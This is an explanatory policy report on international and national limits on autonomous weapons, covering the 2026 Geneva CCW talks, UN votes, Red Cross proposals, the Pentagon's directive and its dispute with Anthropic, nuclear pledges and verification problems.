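Governments and companies have adopted or proposed several limits on autonomy, including the promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches. Most of these limits would hardly lower the share of weapons that hit, because they let software steer a weapon to a target a person has chosen. They could do more to restrict how many weapons a few people can launch at once and to keep a fight from spreading by mistake. But no treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and several of the countries that lead in building them oppose one.

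### Which weapons the Geneva text covers

The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that also covers mines and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV (2026).

On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a non-binding report on what an agreement might contain. They first had to agree on which weapons it would cover. An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. According to a machine-made transcript from the United Nations, the group's chair said shortly before the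 final version was adopted that whether a system counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair said a system counts if people choose only a class of targets and it decides which ones to attack, but not if people have identified a particular formation themselves.

On that reading, the text covers the Harpy, and Ukraine's Hornets if they attack vehicles without a person's approval. It leaves out a drone that can only follow a target its pilot has picked, although this terminal guidance accounts for most of the gain in hit rates that Ukrainians have reported. It also leaves out decision-support software such as Maven, as long as people make the final decision. A complete ban on the weapons the text covers would therefore have prevented few of the strikes in Gaza and Iran.

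The report says that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that can't comply, but it falls well short of a ban. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, or the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Those requirements could have reduced errors that every copy of a program repeats. Norway also regretted the removal of a rule requiring a person to authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets.

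Human Rights Watch adds that the report now refers only to the law of armed conflict and no longer to international law in general. Rules limited to armed conflict would not apply to a government that used armed drones against protesters in peacetime. They would therefore leave out much of the danger Amodei and Scharre describe, that a ruler would no longer need soldiers who might refuse to fire.

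### The November conference

In October 2026, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). A year earlier, the committee had passed a weaker resolution by 156 votes to five, with eight abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The votes show how widely governments support new rules, but they don't bind any government.

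The members of the Convention then held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. Several of them had said in September that another round of discussion would be pointless. Panama suggested cutting the experts' meetings to five days if they had no mandate to negotiate.

The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Russia's procedural objections had also forced the organisers to cancel several meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The article lists the United States, Russia and Israel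 as opponents of binding commitments.

The three opponents had explained their positions differently at a preparatory meeting in September, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes. Russia said existing law was enough and each state should decide how to control its own weapons. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, which is Arkin's argument about precision. The United States praised the experts' report but wanted several more years to work out how existing law applies, along with voluntary exchanges about national practice. Israel said little, but stressed that the report did not settle what form an agreement should take.

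A majority of states could write a treaty outside the Convention, as they did for landmines, but it would bind only those that joined. Singapore's delegate argued that a binding agreement would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. That objection is serious if the danger is a flash war between great powers, but weaker if the danger is armed groups buying autonomous drones, because a treaty could still stop manufacturers in member countries from selling the drones. Its effect would then depend largely on whether exporters such as Turkey, which makes the Kargu, joined. Turkey told the experts that their work should not become the basis for a binding agreement.

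### The Red Cross proposals

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposes two rules that would change more than the experts' report does. The first would ban autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people or that are triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", a phrase also used in the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The second would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars.

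The ban on anti-personnel weapons is aimed at the attacks that Russell and Aguirre fear. In the four-factor estimate, it would lower the number of weapons launched if it kept arms makers from mass-producing them. A government could still use piloted drones, but it would need pilots to fly them. The ICRC argues that software would have difficulty recognising wounded or surrendering soldiers, and warns that police forces, criminals and terrorists could also get hold of such weapons.

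The rule on military objects would reduce the share of wrongly chosen targets. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a day. An army may attack the bus while it carries the troops, but a drone that has learned to recognise it can't detect when it goes back to carrying passengers. A tank, by contrast, remains a military target whoever is near it, although people nearby could still die. The rule would permit most of the attacks that autonomous drones reportedly now make on vehicles in Ukraine, so armies would give up less than under a general ban.

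The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous anti-personnel weapons would be hard for armies to accept. It would prevent a massacre in a city from being carried out legally with such weapons, but it would also forbid software that finds infantry by itself, which an army short of pilots would want. A narrower ban on mass attacks against civilians would be easier for armies to accept, but it would add little, because the law already forbids such attacks and the weapons would still exist.

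### The Pentagon's rule and its dispute with Anthropic

American forces are already subject to Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no fixed level and doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Once tests have shown how a weapon behaves, a commander might meet the standard by deciding where, when and for how long to send it, and against what kind of target.

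The directive therefore limits the number of autonomous weapons only by requiring senior officials to approve most of them. Its main effect is probably to reduce errors, because developers have to test a weapon before those officials let forces use it. The directive binds only the Pentagon, which can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, so its requirements may not survive the update and yearly reviews that the president ordered in June 2026.

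Software companies can also set limits through their terms of sale. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to support the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying the models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. By 11 March it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company had sued the Defense Department and other federal agencies, DefenseScoop reported.

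The Pentagon has a reasonable case. An elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights, and an army can't easily plan if a supplier may forbid a use mid-war. But a lawful weapon can still fail too often. No American law bans autonomous weapons as a class, so if the Pentagon promised only lawful use, its own tests would be the main check on reliability. A supplier may know more about how its model fails than the officials who approve the weapon.

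Anthropic's refusal has a narrow effect. The Pentagon can buy models from other companies, and small drones recognise vehicles with much simpler software. The refusal also did not prevent American forces from reportedly using Claude within Maven in Iran, where people made the final decisions. The refusal matters most for keeping a general-purpose AI system from commanding many weapons, because only a few companies make the most capable systems. If all of them refused, a government would have to train its own or use a model that anyone can download.

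### Nuclear pledges

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but some of them voted against a broader demand at the UN General Assembly in 2025. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command and communications systems, including any that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it.

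Six of the nine nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution, so at least four of the seven that have promised human control must have voted against it. They may have objected to its broader scope or to its reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, so the vote doesn't prove that they want machines to launch missiles.

A pledge not to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons could have a large benefit, and governments would give up little by making it, because few seem to want automated launch. Human oversight of communications and command systems could also catch some failures before they reach a leader. Neither limit would stop a conventional flash war from escalating until a leader chose to use nuclear weapons.

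### Approval in a few seconds

Having a person approve each attack may add little protection if each approval takes only seconds, as one officer reported from Gaza. Suppose software proposes 100 targets and ten are wrong. A reviewer who rejects five of the wrong ones and no others leaves five errors among 95 attacks. A reviewer who has time to catch only one error leaves nine among 99, almost the same rate as with no review.

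But even a hurried approval limits how much a few people can do. The number of people needed is

*attacks × time per approval ÷ time available*

The attack on 100,000 people that Aguirre describes would take 200,000 drones. If each strike needed its own 20-second approval and all the strikes had to happen within an hour, the attacker would need about 1,100 people to approve them. At five minutes per approval, the attacker would need almost 17,000. Those people would all know what they were doing, and some might refuse or warn someone.

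This protection disappears if one approval can cover many attacks. If each approval covered a hundred drones, 11 people would be enough. A rule's wording therefore matters a great deal, and the Geneva text is loose on this point. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Turkey said the text should not require constant direct control. After the experts finished, the Red Cross complained that their report mostly restated general principles instead of giving operational guidance.

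A stricter rule could require a minimum review time, a recent image of the target and a separate approval for each strike. When the target is a building, waiting a few more minutes would make almost no difference to an army, and a recent image might have saved the school in Minab. A crew under missile attack can't wait that long, so a workable rule would probably have to treat air defence differently from planned strikes. However, the Patriot shootings show that hurried air-defence crews also kill friendly pilots.

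In a crisis, even a short pause could let an officer ask whether the other side's first shot was a mistake. The pause helps only if the officer has information that the machine lacks. A rule could require that officers have such information, but commanders might still suspend the rule once they believed the enemy had suspended it.

### Whether anyone could check

Inspectors can't check a limit on autonomy as easily as they can count missiles, because the same drone may wait for human approval with one program and attack by itself with another. Its owner could install the second program after the inspectors leave. Governments also guard their code closely. Turkey, for example, put on record that nothing in the experts' report should require it to share source code or training data.

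Suppose one drone in ten breaks a rule, and inspectors examine 30 at random from a large fleet. If the violation is visible, such as a forbidden warhead, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If it is hidden in software, and they would recognise it in only one of every 20 offending drones they examine, the chance falls to about 14%. Even 14% may be too high, because it assumes that each examination is an independent chance to notice the problem, and inspectors could miss the same well-hidden code every time.

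Records could help where inspections fail. A weapon could record who approved an attack, when, and on what evidence, in a form that is hard to alter. Investigators could then check the record after a suspicious strike without seeing the source code. The deletion of traceability from the Geneva text matters partly for this reason. However, the army that carried out the attack would hold the records and might refuse to release them.

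Russell, in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, thinks that software for autonomous killing will inevitably spread once somebody has written it, so he proposes controlling the machines instead. He wants makers of civilian drones to check their customers, restrict where the drones can fly and include a way to disable them. Governments would watch for people who collect parts in large quantities. He also wants remotely piloted weapons designed so that a software change can't easily make them autonomous.

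Russell admits that such measures wouldn't stop small attacks. He expects the worst attacks with a few home-made weapons to kill hundreds of people instead of dozens. The measures would work better against large numbers of weapons. The 200,000 drones in Aguirre's estimate are about 4% of the consumer drones sold worldwide in 2020, so sellers and governments would have a fair chance of noticing the order. The 6,000 drones that a small cell would need to kill 3,000 people are only about 0.1%. Much smaller drones would also be harder to track, since Russell estimates that a million devices a few centimetres across could fit in one shipping container.

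Customer checks don't restrain a government with its own factories, and counting its drones wouldn't show how many choose their own targets. A treaty might still influence governments that expect to lose little by obeying it. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after joining. Governments would be more tempted to break rules on autonomy, because an army could change its software during a war and gain an advantage the same day.
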